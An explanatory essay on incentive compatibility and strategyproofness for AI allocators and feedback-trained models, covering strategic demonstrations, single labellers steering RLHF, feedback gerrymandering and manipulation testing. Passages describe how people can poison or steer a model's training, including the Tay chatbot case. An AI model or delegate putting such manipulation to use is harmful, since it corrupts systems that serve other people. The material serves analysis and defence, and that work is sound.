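Both theorems assume that people might rank the outcomes in any order. Single-peaked preferences rule out most orders, so the median rule can be strategyproof. The theorems don't apply to deferred acceptance because it assumes each person cares only about their own slot. Ana, for example, is indifferent between the two allocations that give her the afternoon. If she also cared which of her colleagues worked at night, the proof that she can't gain by lying would no longer hold.

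*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals for another approach, which is to pay or charge people for their feedback in ways that make honesty worthwhile. Colleagues who share a machine are unlikely to agree to be charged for their feedback, so the rest of this discussion covers methods without payments.

### Demonstrations that cost something

An *assistance game* is a model in which a robot tries to help a person but has to learn what she wants from what she does. The two share a goal, so she has every reason to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different preferences. The robot watches each person perform a task, infers what they value and then acts to maximise their total benefit. Each person would rather it maximised her own benefit, so she may perform the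 task in a misleading way.

They examine a common type of learning method, which chooses behaviour whose features match the average of the demonstrations. To steer it, a person works out

her demonstration = N × the result she wants − the sum of everyone else's demonstrations,

where N is the number of people. For the notice period, this gives 5 × 6 − 14 = 16, the lie in the opening example. A real task has many features, and some demonstrations are impossible, so she looks for the feasible one that comes closest. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can find it in polynomial time, which means that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. In their small simulated world it took very little time. A designer therefore can't rely on manipulation being too hard to calculate, especially if claimants have AI delegates.

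Their remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the person who takes them. She then maximises

β × the value of her own demonstration + the expected value of what the robot does next,

where β measures how much her own demonstration matters to her. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, honesty is safe under every rule once β is greater than M.

The assistant could use this idea by letting each person set the notice period for her own slots during a trial, then averaging their choices to get a common setting. Someone who wants 6 hours but chooses 16 gets 16 for the whole trial, while each hour she adds moves the common setting by only a fifth of an hour. If her dissatisfaction is proportional to the error, she gains nothing by exaggerating once the trial matters to her at least a fifth as much as the common setting. If small errors hardly bother her, she will still exaggerate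 slightly.

The general condition is much stricter because it covers every rule, including those where a tiny change in one report flips the result. In the simulated world, the strategic person became honest only when β exceeded 100. A few demonstrations will seldom matter that much more than the behaviour of a system that will run for years, but smaller direct consequences still reduce the incentive to be strategic. In a vote among three people over three options, when voting had no direct consequences, a third of possible preferences gave a voter reason to consider how others would vote. That share fell to a ninth when the direct consequences mattered as much as the outcome.

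Fickinger and colleagues apply this to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The researchers argue this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. That is plausible, but the pranksters also sent a very large number of messages, which is a separate problem. Using a median would not have stopped them either if it counted messages rather than people.

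### One labeller against the rest

Developers rarely train language models on demonstrations alone. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers by how much people like them, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that this is a kind of vote. It resembles the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for each rival a voter ranks below it, so voters can hurt a strong rival of their favourite by ranking it last. An and Du list incentive guarantees for such learned systems among the field's open problems.

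Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that estimate each labeller's preferences and then choose the behaviour with the highest total value. They show that one labeller can ruin the result. The table gives numbers for their example, which has five labellers and two styles of answer.

| Feature | Style A | Style B | Who values it |
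|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0 | four labellers, at 0.25 each per unit |
| Humour | 0 | 0.100 | the fifth labeller, at 1 per unit |
| Length | 0 | 0.995 | nobody |

With honest feedback, style A is worth 0.99 in total and style B only 0.10, so the system adopts A, which gives the fifth labeller nothing. She can't claim to care more about humour, because her stated preferences are already as strong as the method allows. Instead, she answers as if she cared only about length. Style B now seems to be worth 0.995, just ahead of A. She gains 0.10, and the true total falls from 0.99 to 0.10. With even less humour in style B, the true total could fall arbitrarily close to zero.

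The example is contrived. Her lie works only because the humour she wants comes with a feature nobody cares about, and she has to know roughly how much the other four care about accuracy.

A strategyproof method would remove her incentive, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any such method can end up with only 1/k of the best total welfare. Their proof turns an election into a training problem and applies Gibbard's theorems. Suppose each of five labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and nothing to the others. They all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them, or 4.95 in total. A method that follows one labeller, fixed or drawn by lot, picks her favourite, for a total of 1. A method that considers only two answers will usually leave out the shared second choice if there are many candidates. A lottery over such methods does no better,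 so the group can count on only about a fifth of the possible welfare.

To do better, they restrict the problem. They assume that the system can turn each feature of its behaviour up or down without affecting the others. Their method then works as follows:

1. It estimates from each labeller's comparisons how much she values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median across labellers, allowing for every combination of values within those margins.
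3. It chooses the behaviour that does best when the true medians are the least favourable ones in that range.

If labellers could state their values directly, honesty would be perfectly safe. A labeller who wants more humour can't get it by claiming to want less, and exaggerating in the right direction does no harm. With comparisons, the estimates contain errors, so a lie may still help a little. The most it can gain is proportional to

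κ × √(d / n),

leaving out a logarithmic term. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ is larger when her comparisons leave parts of the system's possible behaviour untested. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. This is *approximate strategyproofness*, under which lying may pay, but only up to a known amount.

The assumption about features is strong, since an assistant can hardly be both brief and thorough. The welfare guarantee also requires the median to approach the average as more labellers join, which happens when opinions are spread evenly around the average but not when they are lopsided. If three in five labellers value a feature at −1 and the rest value it at +3, the median is −1 and the average is +0.6, however many labellers there are. The method would then suppress a feature that raises total welfare.

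### Votes that ignore strength

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from what a trained system does to people. They summarise it by its *impact*, a list of how much its choices deliver of each feature, averaged over the questions it will face. If ψ is the impact and θᵢ lists how much person i values each feature, her welfare is

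Uᵢ = θᵢ · ψ,

the sum of each feature's value to her times the amount delivered. Zero is what she would get if the system chose at random. Because welfare is a simple sum, finding the best system for a group becomes a standard optimisation problem, and older results about strategyproof rules apply.

One of these is the menu principle, where the items on each person's menu are impacts. People using the shared machine can take different items from their menus, but everyone lives with the same behaviour from a single trained system. The same impact therefore has to be each person's favourite on their own menu, which makes strategyproof rules harder to find.

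Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a family of rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. The system treats each question as a separate vote between two options and counts only which one each person prefers. An extra vote for an option must never make the system less likely to choose it. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, because votes don't record how strongly people feel, and nobody can gain by voting for the option she likes less. The family includes majority voting on every question and *random dictatorship*, which answers each question as a randomly drawn person would. A single model that gives varying answers can reproduce the same average result, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.

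These rules guard against exaggeration by ignoring how much people care, which can lower total welfare. Suppose four people would each gain 1 from one answer and lose 1 from the other, while a fifth would lose 5 from the first and gain 5 from the second. The first answer has a total value of −1 and the second +1. Random dictatorship picks the first answer 80% of the time, for an average of −0.6, while a coin toss would average 0. A majority vote does worse still, because it always picks the first answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship cannot guarantee any fixed share of the possible welfare.

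The losses were smaller in their data. They estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices and calculated how much lower total welfare would be under random dictatorship than under the best possible system.

| People chose between | Welfare lost | Average lead of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| two kidney patients | 15.7% | 66 points |
| two answers from a language model | 26.0% | 60 points |
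| two recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| two groups of people in a road accident | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss is lower where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, they mostly agreed about which features should count in someone's favour but differed over how much. The food figure comes from only 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue, who each made 45 choices. In the kidney data, a large majority usually favours the same patient, so a majority vote on each question would probably lose less than random dictatorship, but the comparison doesn't include majority voting.

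These percentages are measured against the best possible system, which uses everyone's true strength of preference. A developer can't obtain that information if people exaggerate, so the achievable alternative may be worse than the benchmark. The estimates are also based on treating consistency as a sign of strength. Someone who always chooses the younger patient appears to care more about age than someone who does so 80% of the time, though the first person may just be more decisive.

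The same framework explains when ordinary RLHF rewards exaggeration. Suppose four labellers are indifferent between two answers and choose each half the time. A fifth mildly prefers one and honestly picks it 60% of the time. If the system copies the overall frequencies, it gives that answer 52% of the time. If she exaggerates by picking it every time, the share rises to 60%. Once every labeller always picks the answer she prefers, nobody can exaggerate more, and RLHF becomes a strategyproof vote. This result assumes that the training questions have the same mix as those the system will face. The result also doesn't apply to the method that the fifth labeller ruined with her claim about length, because that method picks the style with the highest estimated total instead of copying frequencies.

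### Honest people, chosen by somebody

Even if every labeller is honest, whoever decides which person judges which item can steer the result. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested this with existing judgments of whether a chatbot's responses were safe. Each of 104 people judged three of 104 responses, and three people judged each response. The researchers kept those numbers and the balance of men and women fixed, but used people's past judgments to assign each response to those most likely to call it unsafe. They then trained a model on those people's actual judgments.

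In one division of the data, the trained model flagged 72.4% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 15.6% under an assignment made without looking at past judgments. The effect was much smaller in another division, where the share rose from 0% to 5.0%. For hazard ratings of road videos, the researchers could move the model's scores about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale.

An auditor who counted the judgments from each person and group would have found nothing wrong, just as checking for justified envy could not reveal Boston's walk-zone mistake. In the road data, setting some assignments by a public rule that ignored past judgments brought the upward and downward models closer together. An operator can do the same by drawing the assignments at random and recording them before anyone gives feedback.

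### When each person wants her own share

All of these methods treat the system's behaviour as something people share. How much they help with allocating scarce private goods depends on whether the people who give feedback are also claiming those goods.

The kidney study is close to the shared case, because respondents chose between two other patients. They had opinions about the policy but no kidney at stake, so a vote on each comparison gives them no reason to exaggerate. The people who compared food recipients had various connections with the charity, and someone who worked for a recipient might sincerely vote for organisations like her own.

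When the voters are also the claimants, honest votes can produce a bad allocation. Suppose the assistant asks Ana, Ben and Chloe whether to rotate the night slot or always give it to Chloe. Ana and Ben vote to always give it to Chloe. Neither has misreported anything, and majority voting between two options is strategyproof. Chloe's protection has to come from the priorities or from a rule that the other two can't vote away.

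Random dictatorship also works differently here. If the assistant draws Ana's name, she takes the afternoon and doesn't care who gets the other slots, so her preferences don't determine the rest of the allocation. The assistant could let the next person drawn choose from what is left, but that is serial dictatorship in a random order, which the operator could have used without training a system.

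The proof that a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best welfare doesn't apply directly here, because it assumes that people might rank whole outcomes in any order. But the same limit holds for a different reason when k people want a single slot. As with claims of need, the method is strategyproof only if making a stronger claim doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting the slot. When everyone claims to want it very little, at least one person's chance is no more than 1/k. If she in fact wants it badly, saying so can't raise her chance, so the slot will still usually go to someone who hardly needs it.

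Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose systems that maximise total welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. On the language-model data, this protected the people who were worse off under both RLHF and random dictatorship than they would have been with random answers. The method gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. When the good is scarce, this gives claimants a reason to report that they are close to the minimum, so the allocator again has to check claims of need.

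Strategyproof regression has a similar problem because it assumes that each person wants the prediction about her to be accurate. Huang and colleagues mention the fashion chain Zara, which used store managers' requests to forecast demand. Managers often inflated those requests when popular items were scarce. A manager who expects head office to cut every shipment wants a forecast above her true need, so a method designed for people who want accurate forecasts gives her no reason to report accurately.

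Even a feedback button could create this problem for the shared machine's assistant. If Chloe marks every night slot as a bad result and the developer trains the assistant on those marks, it may learn to give better slots to people who complain. Ana and Ben would then have reason to complain too. The operator can still use feedback on things that affect everyone alike, such as the notice period or the clarity of messages. For questions about who should come first, she could ask people in another institute, who have no slot to win, to judge anonymised cases.

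## Whether incentive compatibility should count as an alignment property

The fixed priorities, the separate copies of the model and the judges from another institute all give Ana, Ben and Chloe less reason to mislead the assistant. An operator might drop these precautions and rely on a capable, well-meaning model instead. Whether the assistant would still serve all three depends on what alignment requires. An *alignment property* is a feature an AI system must have before we would say it serves the people it is meant to serve, and it isn't settled whether incentive compatibility is one.

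The question here is whether claimants have good reason to tell an AI system the truth. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies the reverse problem of how designers who know neither an AI agent's aims nor its abilities could give it reason to report honestly and follow instructions.

*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim for the idea, but it mixes the two directions. It proposes designing the rules around AI agents so that agents pursuing their own goals produce what people want. In its example, a user wants two greedy AI agents to share a cake equally. If the agent that cuts the cake has to choose second, its best move is to cut the cake in half. This example is about controlling AI agents and doesn't depend on the user's honesty, so it gives little reason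 to think that claimants will be honest with an allocator. It does apply to delegates, since a rule that makes honesty safe for Ana also gives her AI delegate no reason to lie for her.

### Reasons to require it

A system that works from false reports may serve nobody's real interests. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers cannot take feedback at face value if people have reason to distort it. An evaluator who dislikes a chatbot's answer can lower its average rating by exaggerating, just as one colleague could raise the average notice period. A model trained on that rating could meet its objective perfectly and still not reflect what the evaluators think. Similarly, when Ana and Ben both misreported under immediate acceptance on the shared machine, the log showed two first choices met,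 but nobody had the slot they most wanted.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as finding fair principles for including "the diversity of values people actually hold", which is hard to do if people misreport their values. Yet the survey has no main section on misreporting and concentrates on other properties, such as whether adding a near copy of an answer changes the result. An and Du do include robustness to manipulation in their list of commonly wanted properties, alongside protection for minorities and transparency. The case for counting incentive compatibility as an alignment property therefore depends more on argument than on agreement among researchers.

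Fairness is another reason, and it persuaded Boston's officials, who did not want families to lose places for ranking schools honestly. Economists had usually treated incentive compatibility as a constraint a rule must meet to reach a good allocation, but Pathak and Sönmez argue that Boston, Chicago and England valued it as a goal in itself. The evidence for this is mixed. England's education secretary did object to the "admissions game", but Chicago's officials were alarmed because children with high scores were missing out, which is a complaint about the allocation. A parents' guide to Seattle's system made the fairness argument more directly in 2009, when the city was returning to immediate acceptance, warning that the new procedure "can punish naive players".

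Honest reports also let people correct a system later. Pathak and Sönmez describe a study in which researchers linked the shortage of minorities in the US Army's senior ranks to racial differences in the branches that cadets said they preferred, but could not explain those differences. The rule that assigned cadets to branches was highly manipulable, so the stated preferences may not have been the real ones, and the Army could not tell whether to change its recruiting or its rule. In Boston, by contrast, researchers could rerun several years of school admissions under different walk-zone policies because the city had adopted a strategyproof rule. An operator who discovers that her priorities were wrong will want to use the assistant's records to rerun past allocations under different priorities.

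### What honest reporting cannot guarantee

The same model could run deferred acceptance in one office and immediate acceptance in another, and only the first would make honesty safe. One objection is therefore that incentive compatibility belongs to the rule and not to the model, but claimants deal with the whole system. If a language model reads their messages and hands out the slots, its behaviour is the rule, so only the model could have the property. If the model only translates messages into rankings, the property belongs to the model and the allocation program together. A well-meaning model would not make up for a bad rule, since an assistant that sincerely tries to meet as many first choices as possible rewards Ben's lie.

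A dictatorship is also incentive compatible. If the assistant always gives the head of department her favourite slot and gives the others whatever is left, in a fixed order, nobody can gain by lying. The same is true if it ignores all messages and hands out slots alphabetically. Incentive compatibility is therefore not enough by itself, but neither are many safety properties. For example, an assistant that refuses every request never leaks confidential data. The remedy is to add another requirement, such as stability, which rules out the alphabetical assistant whenever its allocation gives somebody justified envy.

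Strategyproofness may not be a workable requirement for systems that choose one outcome for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues discuss *anonymity*, the requirement that nothing changes if two voters swap ballots. Anonymity rules out dictators, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no rule without a dictator can choose among three or more outcomes and be strategyproof unless it uses chance or people's preferences are restricted. If strategyproofness were a condition of alignment for every system, hardly any system trained on the feedback of many people could meet it. It can reasonably be a condition only where good rules satisfy it, and the clearest case is sharing out private goods. Serial dictatorship in a random order, for example, treats everyone alike and is strategyproof.

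Conitzer and colleagues recommend choosing properties to suit the setting. Their example is *false-name-proofness*, meaning that nobody gains by taking part under several names. It matters for votes over the internet, but not for a staff meeting where people raise their hands. Incentive compatibility likewise matters when the people who report have something to gain and can learn how to gain it. It matters much less for a survey about kidney patients whom the respondents will never meet.

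Incentive compatibility also does not determine who deserves to come first. Under deferred acceptance, people can safely report their true preferences even if the priorities favour the director's friends. This objection has no full answer. But the operator can't judge whether her priorities are working unless she knows what people want, and she can't reliably learn that from their reports under manipulable rules.

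### What the guarantee costs

Strategyproofness can lower welfare. When an AI system learns one policy for k people, a strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total welfare. How much this counts against incentive compatibility depends on which version one requires.

Zhang and colleagues cite the classical *revelation principle*, which they compare to a free lunch. If everyone plays strategically under some rule and reaches an equilibrium, a second rule can produce the same outcome from honest reports by working out each person's best strategy and playing it for her.

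In the earlier example of three claimants, where immediate acceptance beat a lottery, the allocator could ask how much each claimant cares about the best good, then rank that good first for anyone who cares a lot and the second good first for anyone who doesn't. Nobody gains by lying if the others are honest, and everybody still does better than in the lottery. But a claimant can gain by lying if someone else lies. If claimant 1 falsely says that she cares little, the allocator ranks the second good first for both her and claimant 3. Claimant 3, who values the best good at 0.6 and the second at 0.4, then gets 0.2 on average by being honest and 0.3 by pretending to care a lot. The rule is therefore incentive compatible in the wider sense but not strategyproof. The allocator also has to know enough about the claimants to work out their best strategies, and a new assistant would not.

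Some of the welfare loss would occur even if everyone were honest, because comparisons between two answers contain little information about how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues report a limit on worst-case welfare that no method learning from such anonymous comparisons can beat.

Another objection is that people may be honest anyway. In laboratory tests, participants ranked more honestly under Kesten's manipulable rule than under deferred acceptance. If people don't notice the profitable lies, a formal guarantee seems to add little. Conitzer and colleagues accept that people have less incentive to manipulate when they know little about the rule or about one another, but they compare relying on this ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security. AI delegates make relying on ignorance even riskier, because they can search for profitable lies with almost no effort.

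A guarantee also does little good if nobody knows about it. Seattle switched from immediate acceptance to deferred acceptance in 1999 but seems to have barely advertised the change. According to Pathak and Sönmez, confusion about the new rule even came up in the school board president's testimony in a lawsuit. For a decade, families could safely rank schools honestly, but many probably did not know it. An operator who adopts a strategyproof rule should therefore tell users that ranking honestly is their best strategy.

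### Nearly honest in a large group

Where strategyproofness costs too much, an operator could ask for something weaker. Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a standard for settings with many participants. It relaxes strategyproofness in two ways. Honesty has to be only approximately the best choice, and only on average over what the others might report, not for every possible set of reports. If uᵢ measures how much claimant i values what she gets, the condition is

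average of uᵢ(φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ)) ≥ average of uᵢ(φᵢ(Qᵢ, P₋ᵢ)) − ε, once the group is large enough,

for any small positive number ε. The averages assume that the others' reports are independent draws from the same distribution, in which every report is possible.

The idea behind the weaker standard is that one person among thousands can't affect prices, or things that work like prices, such as the lottery number a child needs for a popular school. A large buyer in an auction where everyone pays the same price per unit may lower that price by understating her demand, but her influence disappears with enough other buyers. Immediate acceptance fails even this standard, because a child who ranks an oversubscribed school second has no chance of getting in, however many children apply.

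The standard has a gap that matters for AI systems. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) points out that all such large-market guarantees limit the incentive to lie one person at a time and assume that people will settle for an approximately best strategy. Suppose 1,000 people use the shared machine, with 200 each wanting 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours' notice for cancellations. The assistant averages their reports and accepts any number from 0 to 30. One person can move the average by at most 0.03 hours, or just under two minutes, so she loses almost nothing by being honest, but she also faces no penalty for exaggerating. If everybody exaggerates as far as it helps them, the people who want 6 hours all report 30, everyone else reports 0, and the average rises from 4 hours to 6, the same two-hour error as with five users. Human users might not bother to lie to gain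 two minutes, but a thousand delegates built on the same model could all find that small advantage on the same day.

The paper also describes a stricter standard, *asymptotic strategyproofness*, which requires honest reporting to be approximately best whatever the others report. Auctions that charge every winner the same price per unit meet Azevedo and Budish's standard but fail this one.

*Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) instead identifies the people for whom honesty is always best, according to how strongly they prefer one good to another. One rule it examines, probabilistic serial, shares out chances of getting each slot. Everyone builds up a chance of getting their favourite remaining slot at the same rate until that slot is fully allocated, then moves on to their next favourite.

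Suppose Ana and Ben have their usual preferences, but Chloe would rather work at night than in the afternoon. These are Ana's chances under the rule.

| Ana ranks first | Afternoon | Morning | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| the afternoon (honest) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| the morning | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

If the afternoon is worth 1 to her, the morning v and the night nothing, she gets 3/4 by being honest and 1/2 + v/3 by lying. Lying therefore helps her only if v is more than 3/4, meaning she likes the morning almost as much as the afternoon. Even then, she gains at most a twelfth of what the afternoon is worth to her. An operator could truthfully tell users that lying can help only people who value two slots almost equally. That promise is weaker than strategyproofness, but it applies to a group of three people, which a large-market guarantee does not.

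### Counting the cases in which lying pays

Most rules in use are neither strategyproof nor close to it, so an operator may need to know which of two flawed rules is worse. She can start with a simple test. She takes claimants whose true preferences she knows, changes one person's report, holds the others fixed and records what that person gains. An and Du call the largest possible gain *regret*:

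regretᵢ = the highest value of uᵢ(φᵢ(Qᵢ, P₋ᵢ)) over all reports Qᵢ, minus uᵢ(φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ)).

A rule is strategyproof if regret is zero for every claimant and every set of preferences. On the shared machine, each person has five false rankings to try, so the test takes 15 runs for each rule.

| | Immediate acceptance, honest | Best result of a lie | Deferred acceptance, honest | Best result of a lie |
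|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | afternoon | afternoon | morning | morning |
| Ben | night | afternoon | afternoon | afternoon |
| Chloe | morning | morning | night | night |

Under immediate acceptance, one claimant in three can gain. Under deferred acceptance, none can.

Pathak and Sönmez use the same test to compare rules. They call a set of true preferences *vulnerable* under a rule if at least one person could gain by misreporting while the others are honest. One rule is more manipulable than another if every set of preferences that is vulnerable under the second is also vulnerable under the first, and at least one set is vulnerable only under the first. By this measure, Chicago's old rule was more manipulable than its replacement. When there are too few places and every pupil ranks every school, the old rule is also at least as manipulable as any rule that meets the minimal fairness standard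 that no pupil loses her favourite school to someone with a lower score. This may explain why Chicago's officials found the old rule so objectionable.

They also prove that deferred acceptance becomes less manipulable as people can list more options. Ghana's secondary schools raised the limit from three choices to four in 2007 and to six in 2008, and Chicago raised its own from four to six in 2010. The shared machine is small enough to check every case, and the table shows how many of the 216 possible sets of true rankings are vulnerable under each rule with the usual priorities. An honest short list here contains a person's true favourites in order.

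| Slots each person may list | Immediate acceptance | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 168 |
| 2 | 84 | 60 |
| 3 | 52 | 0 |

For lists of the same length, deferred acceptance is never more vulnerable to manipulation than immediate acceptance. But deferred acceptance with lists of two is vulnerable in more cases than immediate acceptance with lists of three. Pathak and Sönmez's measure doesn't rank these two, because each is vulnerable in cases where the other is not. Suppose Ana wants the morning most, Ben wants the afternoon most, and Chloe ranks the morning first and the afternoon second. With lists of three, immediate acceptance gives Chloe the night, and she can't do better by lying. With lists of two, deferred acceptance gives her nothing, though she could have had the night by listing it.

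Counting cases gives an answer even where their measure doesn't, but it treats every set of rankings as equally likely and every gain as equally important. An operator who knows what her users usually want could give more weight to the likelier rankings. She should also record how large the gains are, since a rule that allows frequent small gains may do less harm than one that allows occasional large ones.

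### Lies at an honest person's expense

The weakest requirement that still addresses the complaint in Boston is that nobody should gain from a lie that leaves an honest claimant worse off. To check this, the operator records what happens to the other claimants each time a lie succeeds. In all 52 vulnerable cases under immediate acceptance with full lists, the lie leaves an honest colleague with a slot she likes less, as Ben's does to Ana. This holds beyond these cases because immediate acceptance produces an efficient allocation when everyone is honest, so nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off.

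In the 60 vulnerable cases under deferred acceptance with two choices, the liar takes a slot that would otherwise stay empty, and nobody else loses. This is partly because the machine has as many slots as people. In a district with more children than places, a child who adds a safe school to her short list may push out another child.

The requirement is therefore easier to meet than strategyproofness, but it misses one kind of unfairness. Chloe gets nothing with an honest list of two, which is unfair to her even though nobody else profited from her honesty. Strategyproofness would protect her from that loss, but not from mistakes in other people's rankings, such as the wrong guess about Ana's second choice that left both Ana and Chloe with their last choices.

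This suggests holding an AI allocator to different standards for different tasks. Strategyproofness is a reasonable requirement for the daily allocation of slots, because deferred acceptance achieves it while sacrificing little. When the assistant learns a common policy from feedback, strategyproofness may require sacrificing too much, and the operator might instead require that gains from lying be small and not leave honest users worse off.

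### Testing a language model

The test is conclusive for a short program with a fixed list of possible reports, because a computer can try them all. For a rule that a neural network has learned, the test can show that someone would benefit from lying, but not that nobody ever would. An and Du explain that researchers usually search for the most beneficial lie by gradually improving a false report. A weak search may miss it, so the network seems incentive compatible when it isn't. Researchers can sometimes prove a limit on the possible gain, but only for the range of reports they have checked. Zhang and colleagues would add a penalty for regret to the network's training, which reduces the gains from lying but does not rule them out. The designer still has to decide how much honesty to give up for other goals.

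Copying a good rule almost perfectly is not enough either. An and Du describe neural networks that learned to reproduce the winners of well-known voting rules but often lacked the properties that define those rules. In the shared machine example, suppose a learned allocator agrees with deferred acceptance in 215 of the 216 cases, but lets Ana and Ben swap when everyone has their usual preferences. Its agreement rate is 99.5%, yet that one change rewards a lie in two other cases. Ana's earlier lie about mornings works again, and if Ben would rather work at night than in the afternoon, he can get the morning by pretending the opposite.

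A language model that reads messages is even harder to test, since nobody can try every message and the model may give different answers to the same one. The operator should therefore check whether an honest message gives a person at least as good a chance of getting her first choice, and of getting one of her top two, as each rewording does. If a dramatic message raises Chloe's chance of getting the morning but also her chance of getting the night, whether she gains depends on how much she minds working at night.

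The operator needs about 1,600 runs of each message to have a good chance of noticing that a rewording raises Chloe's chance of the morning from 50% to 55%. If the operator instead tries 100 rewordings that make no difference, with 100 runs each, the best will probably seem to win Chloe the morning about 62% of the time by luck alone. The operator should therefore retest the apparent winner on fresh runs before deciding that it works.

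The test also keeps the number of claimants fixed, so it can't detect a gain from using several names. If the assistant draws a random order for the three colleagues and Ana secretly enters a second name, her chance of choosing first rises from a third to a half, although the rule is strategyproof. The test also covers only one allocation, so it misses gains in later ones. An and Du describe bidders in repeated auctions who change their bids to influence what the seller learns about them. To detect this behavior with an assistant that learns from its records, the operator would have to change one person's reports on the first day and add up her gains over the following weeks.

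Passing the test therefore supports only a limited claim, such as that none of the tested messages, sent by invented claimants to one version of the model, raised anyone's chances by more than a few percentage points. The test is still useful because one confirmed gain is enough to show that the model should not be allocating the slots.

A program that runs deferred acceptance allows a much stronger check. In 2007 a parent in Seattle obtained the school district's computer code and confirmed that it did what the board had approved eight years earlier. Nobody can read a language model's weights to check its behaviour this way. But if the model only turns messages into rankings, the operator can still publish the program that allocates the slots.
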